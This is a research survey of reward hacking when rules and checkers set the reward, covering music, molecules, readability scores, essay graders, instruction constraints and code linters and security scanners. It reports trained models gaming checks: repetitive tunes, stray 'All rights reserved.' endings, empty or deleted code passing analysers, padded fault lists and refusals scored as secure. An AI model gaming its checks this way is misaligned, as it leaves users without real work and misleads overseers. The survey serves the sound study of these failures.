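The researchers guarded against outputs that satisfy the rules only trivially. A fragment of a few notes can stay in key and within range without being a tune, so the reward is zero for anything with fewer than eight notes or four bars. A model could also label a tune with the wrong key, so the key checker compares the label with the notes, although it accepts closely related keys. The drawback is that the checker disagreed with the labelled key of 11% of 400 traditional Irish tunes.

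Liu and Tang also looked for signs of monotony that none of the eight checks covers. They counted tunes with three or fewer different pitches, tunes in which every bar was the same, and tunes in which more than half the notes repeated the one before.

| Source | Met all requirements | Three pitches or fewer | All bars identical | Mostly repeated notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Irish tunes | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
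| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.8% | 28.9% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 58.0% | 22.9% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.4% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 53.0% | 28.1% | 7.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 19.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

"Untrained" means not trained with the musical reward. The compliance figures cover all 2,180 test prompts, but the monotony figures cover only outputs that the music software could read, which were fewer than half for the untrained Qwen models.

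The trained 4B model met all the requirements about three times as often as Llama-3.1-70B, but it was also far more likely to write a tune with only two or three pitches. The untrained model wrote such tunes even more often, so the reward did not cause this pattern, though it did little to discourage it. Repeating an in-range note adds no leap and keeps the tune in range, so repetition is a safe way to meet several requirements.

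The two Qwen models also changed in different directions under the same kind of reward. Tunes of mostly repeated notes nearly disappeared from the 4B model's output but rose to more than half of the 8B model's. Sequence Tutor's heavy penalty had eliminated that fault in all three versions. Without such a penalty, the outcome seems to have depended on each model's initial tendencies and on chance.

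Some of the monotony comes from the prompts, which may require repeated sections or a narrow range. But Llama generated much more varied tunes from the same prompts. The difference remained when Liu and Tang compared models only on prompts that did not require repeated sections.

A tune could partly meet the requirement for repeated sections by repeating one section throughout. In the form ABAB, the first and third sections must match, the second and fourth must match, and A must differ from B. Four identical sections fail only the last condition. On a prompt that asked only for this form, such a tune earned 0.49 out of 1 under the main reward. A correct tune earned 1, so this was not a degenerate optimum in the strict sense, but a policy could settle there before finding anything better.

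How often the model produced four identical sections depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores. In runs that started from a model already fine-tuned on Irish tunes, 15 of 120 outputs had four identical sections under the main reward. Changing the balance between partial credit and the bonus for meeting every requirement raised the number to 65 in one run and 74 in another. In another variant, Liu and Tang gave four identical sections no credit for form, but the share still averaged 76% over two runs. That variant changed several parts of the reward at once, so the cause is unclear. Runs that started from the ordinary language model were much steadier. With each reward, at least 87% of their outputs met every requirement in the tests of musical form.

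Reinforcement learning also pushed the model toward shorter outputs, which was useful here. The model fine-tuned on Irish tunes wrote 39.2 bars on average, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 28.7, closer to the 19.9 bars of real tunes.

Liu and Tang did not ask anyone to listen to the music. They say the most likely misuse of the method is to treat a compliance score as a quality score, and the monotony figures support that warning.

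### Rules as safeguards for learned rewards

Hand-written musical rules can contradict one another and seldom suit every style, so some designers learn the main reward from real music and keep rules for known failures. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025) describes a system that adds chords to a melody and is rewarded by models that judge how well the two fit together. The paper reports that reinforcement learning can lead to repetition and collapse, and the system's developers added penalties for holding chords too long, for silence and for ending early.

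A follow-up, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), gives exact limits. The system loses reward if it plays the same chord more than four times in a row, or if it is silent for more than 4% of the time while the melody is active, after a short grace period. The rule against silence prevents the system from avoiding wrong chords by playing nothing.

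Learned rewards can narrow a model's output too. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano-music generator using a model's predicted aesthetic ratings as the reward. The average rating improved in a study with 14 listeners, but too much optimisation sharply reduced the variety of the music.

### Molecules that score well

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, in which letters stand for atoms. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. A network that writes melodies one note at a time can therefore write molecules one character at a time, and Jaques and colleagues used this approach in their second experiment. Only about a third of the strings their original network wrote described valid molecules.

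The new reward combined validity with three measures that chemists use to judge a possible drug. The first, logP, compares how readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, and in water. The second estimates how easy the molecule is to make. The third, QED, combines several properties into a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1. The reward also penalized unrealistically large carbon rings.

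The model found two exploits. It repeatedly wrote the one-letter string "N", which represents ammonia, a valid and very simple molecule. It also wrote "CCCCC...", a chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. The researchers then penalized any string shorter than the shortest in the training data and any run of carbon atoms longer than the longest there.

The penalties excluded these extremes, but the final model still moved toward them. Over 100,000 samples, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to make. Average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, while drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The model tended to write simple molecules with more carbon than before.

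Drug-likeness fell even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and ease of synthesis. Carbon was also highly probable under the original network, so the reward for probable characters did little to discourage it. They suggest giving drug-likeness more weight. The scales of the measures may also have mattered. If the designers had simply added the raw scores, the gain of 2.14 in logP would have been about eight times the loss of 0.26 in drug-likeness.

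LogP, a measure of how oily a molecule is, is a sensible guideline for chemists, but it became a bad target when the model was rewarded for continually raising it. Oily molecules are often poor drugs because they dissolve badly in water and stick to many proteins besides the intended one. Chemists therefore look for a suitable logP rather than the highest possible one.

Later researchers met the same problem with docking scores, which are computer estimates of how well a molecule fits a target protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a single run that optimised only this score, done specifically to show how easy it is to exploit. The best-scoring molecules were oily and full of carbon, and the researchers concluded that they were "not meaningful molecules". *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains that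 a long, flexible carbon chain touches the protein in more places, which raises the docking score but makes the molecule harder to manufacture and less able to pass through cell membranes.

Training a model on real molecules can reduce such failures. In the benchmark *GuacaMol* (2018), a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects molecules, scored slightly higher than a neural network trained on existing molecules. But when the benchmark's developers applied separate quality filters to the top 100 molecules for each task, the neural network's molecules were considerably better.

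Standard tests don't always detect poor molecule generators. Renz and colleagues, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, built a trivial model, AddCarbon, that inserts a carbon atom into known molecules. According to Hunter Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, it earned near-perfect scores on widely used tests of whether a generator's output resembles real chemistry.

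Renz and colleagues also optimised molecules against one predictive model and checked them with control models not used in the optimisation. The molecules scored higher on the first model than on the controls, which suggested that the optimiser had exploited the first model's quirks. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* disputes this interpretation, because the scores had differed on the original data before any optimisation. In a repeat of the test on data where the scores agreed at the start, the same three algorithms produced no major gap. A gap between the reward and an independent check is therefore evidence of reward hacking only if it grows during training.

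## What gets written when grammar checks, readability formulas and style rules set the reward?

The Flesch–Kincaid formula converts a text into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A score of 8 means an average eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14, should understand the text. Every sentence has at least one word and every word at least one syllable, so the lowest possible score is 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −3.40, which is the score of "Go. Go. Go."

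J. Peter Kincaid and his colleagues derived the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula for the US Navy in 1975 by testing how well sailors understood passages from training manuals. They wanted to estimate how much schooling a reader would need to understand a text that someone had written to explain something. The formula ignores meaning, grammar and word order, which the manuals' writers had already taken care of.

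For *Health Text Simplification* (Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues, 2024), nurses rewrote cancer information for patients. One of their sentences reads "A cancer that starts in your liver is called primary liver cancer." It has 12 words and 18 syllables, which gives a grade of 6.8. Adding three full stops turns it into "A cancer. That starts in your liver. Is called. Primary liver cancer." This lowers the grade to 3.3 but makes the text harder to read.

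Like the oiliness of a drug molecule, readability has a useful range, and a reward that keeps rising pushes the policy far past it.

### Short sentences and "All rights reserved."

In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. The model had already learned from about 3,000 abstracts paired with the plainer summaries that a journal prints beside them. The researchers first rewarded it for a low score on the Automated Readability Index, a relative of Flesch–Kincaid that counts characters instead of syllables. The model often over-compressed the abstracts, sometimes to a single sentence. Because the index uses averages, it doesn't penalize leaving out findings, and one easy sentence can score as well as ten.

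They then replaced the index with a reward in two parts. One part scores each word by how often it appears in English Wikipedia, on a logarithmic scale, so "big" gets 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3. The other subtracts points for long sentences. The researchers kept the weight on sentence length low because the model could already shorten sentences and needed a stronger reward for replacing jargon.

Both rewards lowered the average reading grade from 15.5 to about 12.5, roughly the end of high school. Under the index, the average sentence shrank from 20.6 words to 16.4, but the words became hardly any more common. The version of the two-part reward with the lowest grade produced sentences averaging 17.7 words and used words about 1.6 times as common as before. Readers of the texts written under the index still had to cope with the technical terms, although both sets of texts had almost the same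 grade.

The two-part reward led to a different exploit. The model began to end its texts with stray phrases such as "(show more)" and "All rights reserved." Adding "All rights reserved." to a text of eight 20-word sentences would reduce the average sentence length to 18.1 words without making any of the eight easier to read. That reduction alone would lower the Flesch–Kincaid grade by 0.7. These endings became more common as training went on. When the researchers raised the weight on sentence length to 0.5, the endings appeared within a few hundred steps and training soon collapsed.

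Wang and colleagues used several measures to limit the loss of meaning. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the model trained on examples. Without it, they warn, the policy might just repeat a frequent word such as "is". They gave unfinished texts a fixed low score. They also tried an extra reward to discourage the stray endings, with little success. They watched each run and kept the version of the model from just before its language began to deteriorate.

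The versions of the model that the researchers kept wrote text about as close in meaning to the human-written summaries as the model's output before reinforcement learning, according to an automatic measure. The researchers also read the rewritten versions of ten abstracts and found no invented claims. In models trained for longer, however, they noticed vague or very short statements and some invented claims. The published scores therefore come from runs that people stopped before these problems set in, and the texts with the highest possible reward would probably have been much worse.

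### Aiming at a reading level

A designer can also reward the policy for reaching a chosen level. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, did this for news summaries, using the Flesch Reading Ease score. On this older scale, higher numbers mean easier text, and 90 suits an 11-year-old. If *t* is the requested score and *s* the score of the summary, the reward is

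*R* = exp(−(*s* − *t*)² / (2 × 10²))

A summary that hits the target score exactly gets a reward of 1, one that misses by 10 points gets 0.61, and one that misses by 20 gets 0.14. "Go. Go. Go." scores about 121 on this scale, so it would get less than 0.01 if the target were 90.

Setting a target readability score removes the incentive to push the score to an extreme, but it doesn't require the text to make sense. Shuffling the words within each sentence of a perfect summary leaves its score unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues relied on their starting model, already trained on human-written summaries, to supply the content. Reinforcement learning reduced the average gap between actual and target scores from about 15 points to 11.8.

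Another of their methods used the same readability score without further training. While writing, the program looked up to 20 tokens ahead and favoured words likely to lead to the requested level. The average gap from the requested level fell to 4.5 points, but generating the possible continuations meant each summary required more computation.

Easier summaries also tended to be less specific. The college-level summary of an article about diet reported that children who ate more fat had slower reactions and poorer working memory. The summary for 11-year-olds said they "performed worse in a game". That may be a reasonable simplification for a child, but the readability score does not measure how much information is lost.

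Naming a target is not enough if the reward continues to rise beyond it. Rahman and colleagues set a target grade of 6.5 and used the reward

*R* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6.5 − grade) / 6.5))

This score is 0.5 at the target and 0.82 for "Go. Go. Go." To keep such outputs from scoring highest, the researchers combined it with a second score so that a low value on either lowered the total. In one version, the second score measured how close the new text's meaning was to the original's. In the other, a classifier trained on the nurses' work estimated the probability that a text was a simplification.

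The main metric was SARI, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with those in the nurses' version. The model Llama-3-8B scored 25.2 without training. Training with the formula and the similarity score reduced this to 20.4, while training with the formula and the classifier raised it to 55.0.

The reading grades make the classifier's advantage less clear. Texts from the classifier version averaged grade 8.2, slightly above the originals' 8.1, while texts from the similarity version averaged 7.4. The nurses had lowered the average by less than half a grade, so a model could come close to their versions partly by changing little. The classifier version also had no advantage with Llama-2-7B, which scored 28.4 untrained, 30.0 with the similarity version and 29.0 with the classifier version.

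In another experiment, the models first learned from a different collection of medical texts that people had simplified, and both rewards then raised the SARI scores of both models. With the classifier, Llama-3 reached 51.1, below the 55.0 it had reached without the extra examples, but Llama-2 rose from 35.2 to 74.4. Three nurse practitioners compared this version of Llama-2's sentences with human simplifications without knowing which were which. In 84% of their judgements, both versions preserved the original meaning. Llama-2 seems to have learned from the human examples what a simplification looks like, which it could not learn from the formula. *Keep it Simple*, a 2021 system for simplifying text, also supplements its readability score, with rewards for fluency and content.

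### Does a reward for grammar produce simpler speech?

A grammar check only prohibits errors, and a short, familiar sentence leaves little room for them. Even a formal grammar that defines a data format may accept a record whose fields are all empty.

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) studied grammar rewards in small models trained on transcripts of adults talking to children. It mainly examined how parents' responses might help a child learn. For comparison, it included an idealised reward aimed directly at grammatical errors.

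This reward came from a classifier trained on BLiMP and Zorro, two collections of sentence pairs generated from templates written by linguists. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. The reward was therefore a learned approximation of expert rules.

The grammar reward made the models better at preferring the correct sentence in each pair and at writing grammatical sentences of their own. The first improvement is weak evidence of learning, because the classifier had been trained on the same collections used for the test. The second is more convincing, because other programs judged the sentences the models wrote.

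The gains came with simpler speech, at least in vocabulary, which was less varied in the model with the grammar reward than in any other model compared. Its published samples include "there is a horse", "that is a girl" and "that is a chair". The nine samples average 4.4 words, while the eight from the model without such training average 6.6 and include "have you not any other little boys?" These samples are too few to establish a difference in length, and Liu and colleagues plot average length without giving figures.

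They argue that some narrowing is a normal part of learning grammar, since a speaker has to stop using wrong constructions. They add that the least varied condition had the clearest gains on the sentence pairs, so a loss of variety need not prevent general learning. However, the classifier's training data overlaps with the test, which weakens the second point.

The researchers had also blocked the easiest ways to earn the reward. Any utterance that was shorter than three tokens or didn't end within 20 received a reward of −1. Training gave a small bonus for unpredictability, penalised large departures from the original model and continued to include some ordinary language learning. Each practice utterance began with one or two words from real adult speech. Because of these safeguards, the experiment can't show whether the grammar reward alone would have led the models to say only "Yes."

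One of the rewards based on parents' behaviour, which predicted how much a parent's reply would reuse the structure of the child's sentence, also improved grammar. It raised the probability that an utterance was grammatical by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the amount of earlier training. The analysis controlled for utterance length, so shorter speech doesn't explain the whole gain. Parents presumably reuse well-formed sentences more often than badly formed ones, so their replies carry information about grammar without checking any rule. A reward based on warm or approving replies made utterances longer and less grammatical.

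The incentives change when the model must correct a given sentence and the trainer has an answer key. In *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a model Chinese sentences, about 54% of which contained an error. The model earned 2.1 points for a correct repair and lost 0.1 points for changing a correct sentence. It earned more, at least 4 points, for leaving a correct sentence alone, because language models tend to rewrite correct text.

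An empty answer earns almost nothing under this scheme, since it matches no entry in the key. Copying every sentence unchanged is a more rewarding shortcut, earning an average of 1.8 out of a possible 3.0 if the reward for leaving a correct sentence alone is 4 points. The trained model did not end up copying everything, and Li and colleagues report that it found noticeably more of the errors than earlier systems. Without an answer key, a trainer can use a grammar checker as one signal among several, as the training method ALaRM does with LanguageTool.

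### Nonsense that earned top marks

Many automated essay graders have the opposite bias from readability formulas and give higher marks for long words and long texts. E-rater, a program made by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores an essay by adding up weighted features, such as its grammatical errors, the rarity and length of its words, and the number and length of its sections. ETS chose the weights to match the scores human readers had given to large collections of student essays.

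In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, and three students set out to show that an essay could have all these features and mean nothing. In four weeks they built the BABEL generator, which writes an essay from up to three keywords. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

For *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) submitted 38 such essays to a paid practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, a US test for admission to postgraduate study. All received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received the top score. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman had lengthened some of them by mixing the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords. He also cites a supporter of machine grading who ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs and got only 2s and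 3s.

Perelman points out that the essays, usually described as grammatical nonsense, also contain plain errors in articles and prepositions. He cites research in which the classroom version of e-rater detected only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors. The generator could therefore benefit both from errors the checker missed and from the lack of any test of meaning.

Four people read a description of e-rater's scoring features and designed a program around them. The episode shows that worthless, high-scoring essays exist and are easy to find. Because nobody trained a model on e-rater's scores, we can't tell from this case how quickly reinforcement learning would find such essays.

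In response to BABEL, the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor trained a classifier that distinguished BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy (*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, 2018). It flagged 76 of 434,656 responses from real exams, and human graders had already given all 76 the lowest score or marked them as impossible to score. In important exams, a flagged essay usually goes to a person for review. The researchers noted that students were unlikely to write anything so incoherent in an exam.

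Perelman agrees that no student could use BABEL in an examination room, so he considers the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. But students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, which the detector does not check for. He also notes that the newer e-rater still gave the nonsense respectable marks. The essays now got 3s and 4s on the two tasks that resembled those of the graduate examination. About three-quarters of the essays got 5s on a test for future teachers, and almost all did on one English-proficiency task.

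This problem is more serious when the writer is a policy in training than when it is a student. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change, so a student with a memorised word list would gain little. A policy in training can change every word and make millions of attempts. It would also optimise against the detector, as it does against the other rules, and could learn to write nonsense unlike BABEL's.

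### Word counts, keywords and emoji

Some style rules are unambiguous, such as a minimum word count, a ban on a particular word or an emoji at the end of every sentence. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attached as many as six such constraints to ordinary requests and trained language models to satisfy them. Small programs checked the constraints, and the reward was a weighted sum of the constraints met. The programs did not check whether the response answered the request.

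The researchers tested the models on IFEval, which uses types of constraint that appeared in training, and on IFBench, which uses new types. They also used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to general prompts with those of a reference system. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open language model.

| Test | Before | Constraint checks only | Checks plus preference reward |
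|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of constraint (IFEval) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| New types of constraint (IFBench) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| General answer quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The model learned a real skill from the checks, since it improved greatly on types of constraint it had never practised. Its scores on standard tests of mathematics and knowledge fell only slightly, but its general answers became much worse. In one example, it had to say how far a flower shop should cut its prices, in at least 972 words, with four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted passages. It repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned the shop.

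Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned preference model to the reward. An answer that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if its preference score was above 7, roughly the average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. An answer that met no constraint got no bonus, however good it was. With one constraint of weight 1, a good answer that met it therefore earned 2 points, while a list of keywords that met it earned 0.5.

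The run with the preference reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points that had been dropped on AlpacaEval 2, but it lost more than half of the improvement on familiar constraints and about three-quarters of the improvement on new ones. The preference reward helped, but it mostly moved the model back toward where it had started. Some of the difference may come from other settings, such as the length of the run.

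In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on the same kind of data with five model set-ups. When the constraint checks were the only reward, average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. But a strong language model also rated how well the responses answered the underlying requests, and the average rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

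The failures included very short answers. Asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, one trained model wrote only "config". The flower-shop prompt had required many words and led to a long, empty response, but this prompt only limited repetition, so a single word satisfied it. Asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with unusual bullet points, the same model produced the bullet points and the four terms but no definitions. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

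Some loss of quality might be unavoidable because a constraint can make a good answer harder to write, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. But Yoon and colleagues found that quality also fell, by 1.3 points on average, on prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. The untrained model had shown it could comply and give a better answer, as with the Python function, where its original explanation passed the check and received 7 out of 10. The fall was larger, at 2.1 points, on prompts that the model passed only after training.

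The gains also did not extend far beyond what the programs could check. On three other benchmarks, where model judges assess a wider range of instructions, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. When the researchers added a bonus based on how probable the response was given the request alone, the trained models won 40. With the bonus, average compliance on IFBench reached only 34.6%, but the quality rating stayed at 4.6.

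Large commercial models have a similar problem. Among those Yoon and colleagues tested, higher compliance on IFBench tended to go with less helpful answers. When a question required the answer to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Three model judges gave this an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for its answer to the same question without the requirement. Such models are trained with many rewards, so these results can't show that constraint checks caused the problem. The released versions of OLMo 3, an open model family, provide somewhat more direct evidence. In all three pairs the researchers compared, the version with additional reinforcement learning complied more often and answered less well, though its training also included other tasks.

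## What do models write when a linter or security scanner grades the code?

Linters, type checkers and most security scanners use static analysis. They parse the source text into a tree of functions, statements and expressions, then look for faults in the tree without running the program.

A linter such as Pylint mostly looks for local patterns. If a file imports Python's math module and never uses it, Pylint reports an unused import. It also reports missing documentation, badly formed names and functions with too many arguments. A type checker such as MyPy works out what kind of value each expression can produce and reports operations that don't fit, such as dividing text by a number. Some security scanners look for risky calls, such as Bandit, which reports code that uses the outdated hash function MD5. Others follow data through the program.

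A scanner can find code that is vulnerable to SQL injection by tracing the path from a customer's input to a database query, without anyone attempting an attack. Suppose a shop's program pastes the maximum price a customer types into the text of a query. A customer who types "0 OR 1=1" instead of a number changes the meaning of the query, and the database returns every row. The program is safe if the query contains a placeholder and the program sends the price separately, because the database then treats the price only as a value.

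### How Pylint's score rewards padding

Pylint sorts its findings into errors, warnings, refactoring suggestions and breaches of convention, and combines them into a score out of 10:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring suggestions + convention breaches) / statements

The score cannot go below 0, and a fatal error, which stops Pylint from analysing the file, also gives 0.

Pylint gives a function with 10 statements, one error and three warnings a score of 10 − 10 × 8/10 = 2. Adding 30 copies of the statement "total += 0", which changes nothing, raises the score to 10 − 10 × 8/40 = 8 without fixing any of the faults. By default, Pylint flags functions with more than 50 statements, but the flag counts as a single refactoring suggestion, and a policy could avoid it by spreading the padding over several functions.

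Padding raises the score only if the program has faults. A file with just a one-line description and the statement "print(0)" has none, so it scores 10 without padding.

A plain count of violations removes the incentive to pad and creates one to delete. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used such a count. Their analyser combines Pylint, Bandit, MyPy and several other tools, and gives each finding a weight from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical flaw. If *W* is the sum of the weights, the quality reward is

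*r* = 1 / (1 + *W*)

A program with one finding of medium severity (weight 2.5) gets a reward of 0.29, regardless of its length, and an empty file gets 1. Robeyns and Aitchison did not use this reward alone, and their results were good, as described below.

### Empty programs and insecure queries

Yao and colleagues, whose model learned to write empty programs and comments, went on to develop a training method called REAL. Its security detector covers 18 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. The detector first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easier to trace users' input through the code. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed flaws, so the detector is cautious about accepting that a program has made an input safe.REAL adds unit tests to the reward:

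*r* = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

The static analysis still gives a quality score of 1 or 0, but a program that fails to run gets −1 instead. The researchers describe the two parts as averaged, which corresponds to α = 0.5. An empty program that runs without an error would still earn 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has one defect, and more than the 0.25 for a defective program that passes half its tests. Under REAL, an empty program is no longer the best available answer, because a clean program that works earns 1.

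To separate the effects of the two parts, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on each part alone and on both together. They tested the models on 519 algorithm problems (APPS+), whose solutions they checked with MyPy, and on two security collections, one of 164 varied tasks (SecCodePLT+) and one of 85 database tasks (SafeSQL). Each cell in the table gives, in order, the percentages of programs that passed all the unit tests, the static analysis, and both. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

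| Test set and model | Untrained | Analysis only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+, 0.5B | 20 / 22 / 5 | 4 / 99.8 / 4 | 25 / 17 / 8 | 31 / 96 / 29 |
| APPS+, 3B | 50 / 14 / 10 | 47 / 94 / 44 | 56 / 15 / 11 | 55 / 93 / 52 |
| APPS+, 7B | 59 / 16 / 11 | 56 / 94 / 54 | 67 / 15 / 12 | 67 / 92 / 62 |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 13 / 36 / 4 | 7 / 93 / 7 | 73 / 14 / 9 | 59 / 80 / 40 |
| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28 / 34 / 11 | 16 / 90 / 12 | 77 / 28 / 21 | 74 / 85 / 60 |
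| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 30 / 39 / 11 | 34 / 84 / 29 | 78 / 35 / 29 | 76 / 83 / 62 |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41 / 54 / 20 | 35 / 100 / 35 | 78 / 5 / 2 | 76 / 89 / 69 |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 60 / 46 / 27 | 55 / 100 / 55 | 86 / 8 / 6 | 85 / 100 / 85 |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 65 / 88 / 59 | 64 / 100 / 64 | 87 / 6 / 4 | 86 / 100 / 86 |

When analysis was the only reward, the smallest model passed the MyPy check on 518 of the 519 algorithm problems, but its working programs fell from 102 to 23. The largest model's working programs fell only from 306 to 293, and the number that were both working and clean rose from 56 to 281. For that model, a rule reward that didn't test whether the code worked achieved most of what the combined reward did.

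The table does not show what the failing programs looked like. The smallest model's results are consistent with empty programs like those in the early runs, but tidy programs that do the wrong thing would produce the same figures.

Rewarding the model only for passing tests caused the opposite problem. On the database tasks, this training raised the largest model's number of working programs from 55 to 74 out of 85, but cut the number of programs without a detected security flaw from 75 to 5. The tests didn't check security, and a likely reason for the drop is that pasting a user's input straight into a query gives the right answer when the input is ordinary.

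The combined reward produced the most programs that passed both checks in all nine comparisons. But on SecCodePLT+, the smallest model did better when the researchers trained it to imitate safe solutions instead, with 46% of its programs passing both checks compared with 40% with the combined reward.

The two parts of the reward also improved at different speeds. In one database task that Yao and colleagues followed, the program had to find rooms that met either of two price conditions. The smallest model began with an insecure query that required both conditions. It soon learned to use placeholders, which made the query safe, but it didn't correct the logic until later in training.

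One weakness of the study is that the detectors supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit a detector's blind spots would score as well as one that wrote secure code. The unit tests do not have this problem. The researchers also trained models with security unit tests in place of the detector, and in all six comparisons the models trained with the detector wrote more programs that worked.

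### Refusing to write code, and deleting it

A coding assistant can also avoid writing vulnerable code by writing no code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with Amazon's code analyser CodeGuru as the security check. They noticed that a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing could lead to reward hacking, because a response without code always counts as secure, a vacuous pass like that of the empty file.

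They could not give such responses a reward of 0, because an assistant should refuse to write malware and because they considered a refusal better than vulnerable code. They settled on 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. With these values, attempting a task earns more on average than refusing only if the code is secure more than 80% of the time. A model that falls below that rate on some kind of task would still earn more by refusing.

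Other parts of the training discouraged needless refusals. The model was also trained on ordinary programming problems with unit tests, and on basic security questions for which a refusal received no reward. Liu and colleagues report that the finished model refused harmless requests less often than before.

A model can delete the code it is asked to repair even without training on an analyser's verdicts. In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o repair scripts in which an analyser had found faults. The scripts were written in PowerShell, a Microsoft language for administering computers. The researchers inspected 50 repairs by hand. Forty-eight preserved what the script did, and the other two were empty and passed the analyser. One of the two original scripts was an administrative script several hundred lines long. It broke two rules, one against abbreviated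 command names and one about the order of terms in a comparison. GPT-4o deleted the whole script, although a few small edits would have fixed it.

If 4% of a policy's repairs are already empty and the reward gives them full marks, reinforcement learning only has to make them more common. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the analyser as part of the reward. At some stages of training, the model deleted large parts of a script or all of it.

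They stopped the run each time they found such behaviour and changed the reward. The final version gave −10 for a missing or unparseable script. It also rewarded similarity to a reference repair, because a good repair usually changes only a line or two. A script reduced to one harmless command would parse but look nothing like the reference.

The model also had to list the faults in each script, and it learned to pad the list. It sometimes listed every line number in a range such as 1 to 1,300, with the same text for each. The early reward counted only how many of the real faults appeared in the list, so a list of every line scored well. The researchers replaced this reward with a measure that also penalises false alarms.

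Reinforcement learning raised the share of scripts that passed the analyser after repair from 77.6% to 86.6%, but that figure doesn't show whether the scripts still worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues report fewer deletions as the reward improved but give no count.

### A case where Pylint beat the tests

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) got better results with Pylint as the reward than with unit tests. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The main training problems were so hard for DiffuCoder that almost none of its programs passed the tests. The test reward stayed near zero and gave the model little to learn from, but Pylint could still score some failing programs higher than others.

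The researchers tried five rewards separately. The table gives DiffuCoder's scores on three programming benchmarks. A problem counts as solved only if all three of the model's programs for it passed every test.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Answer contains some code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
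| Code can be parsed | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

On HumanEval, training with a Pylint reward beat training with a test reward by 13.2 points, but a reward for producing any code at all achieved 11.3 of those points. DiffuCoder reached nearly the maximum on that any-code reward early in training, and a policy stops learning once every answer in a group earns the same reward. The resulting model was therefore probably close to the starting model. If so, most of the gap arose because training on the test reward, which gave almost no signal, made the model worse, and Pylint added only a little. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report scores for the models before reinforcement learning.

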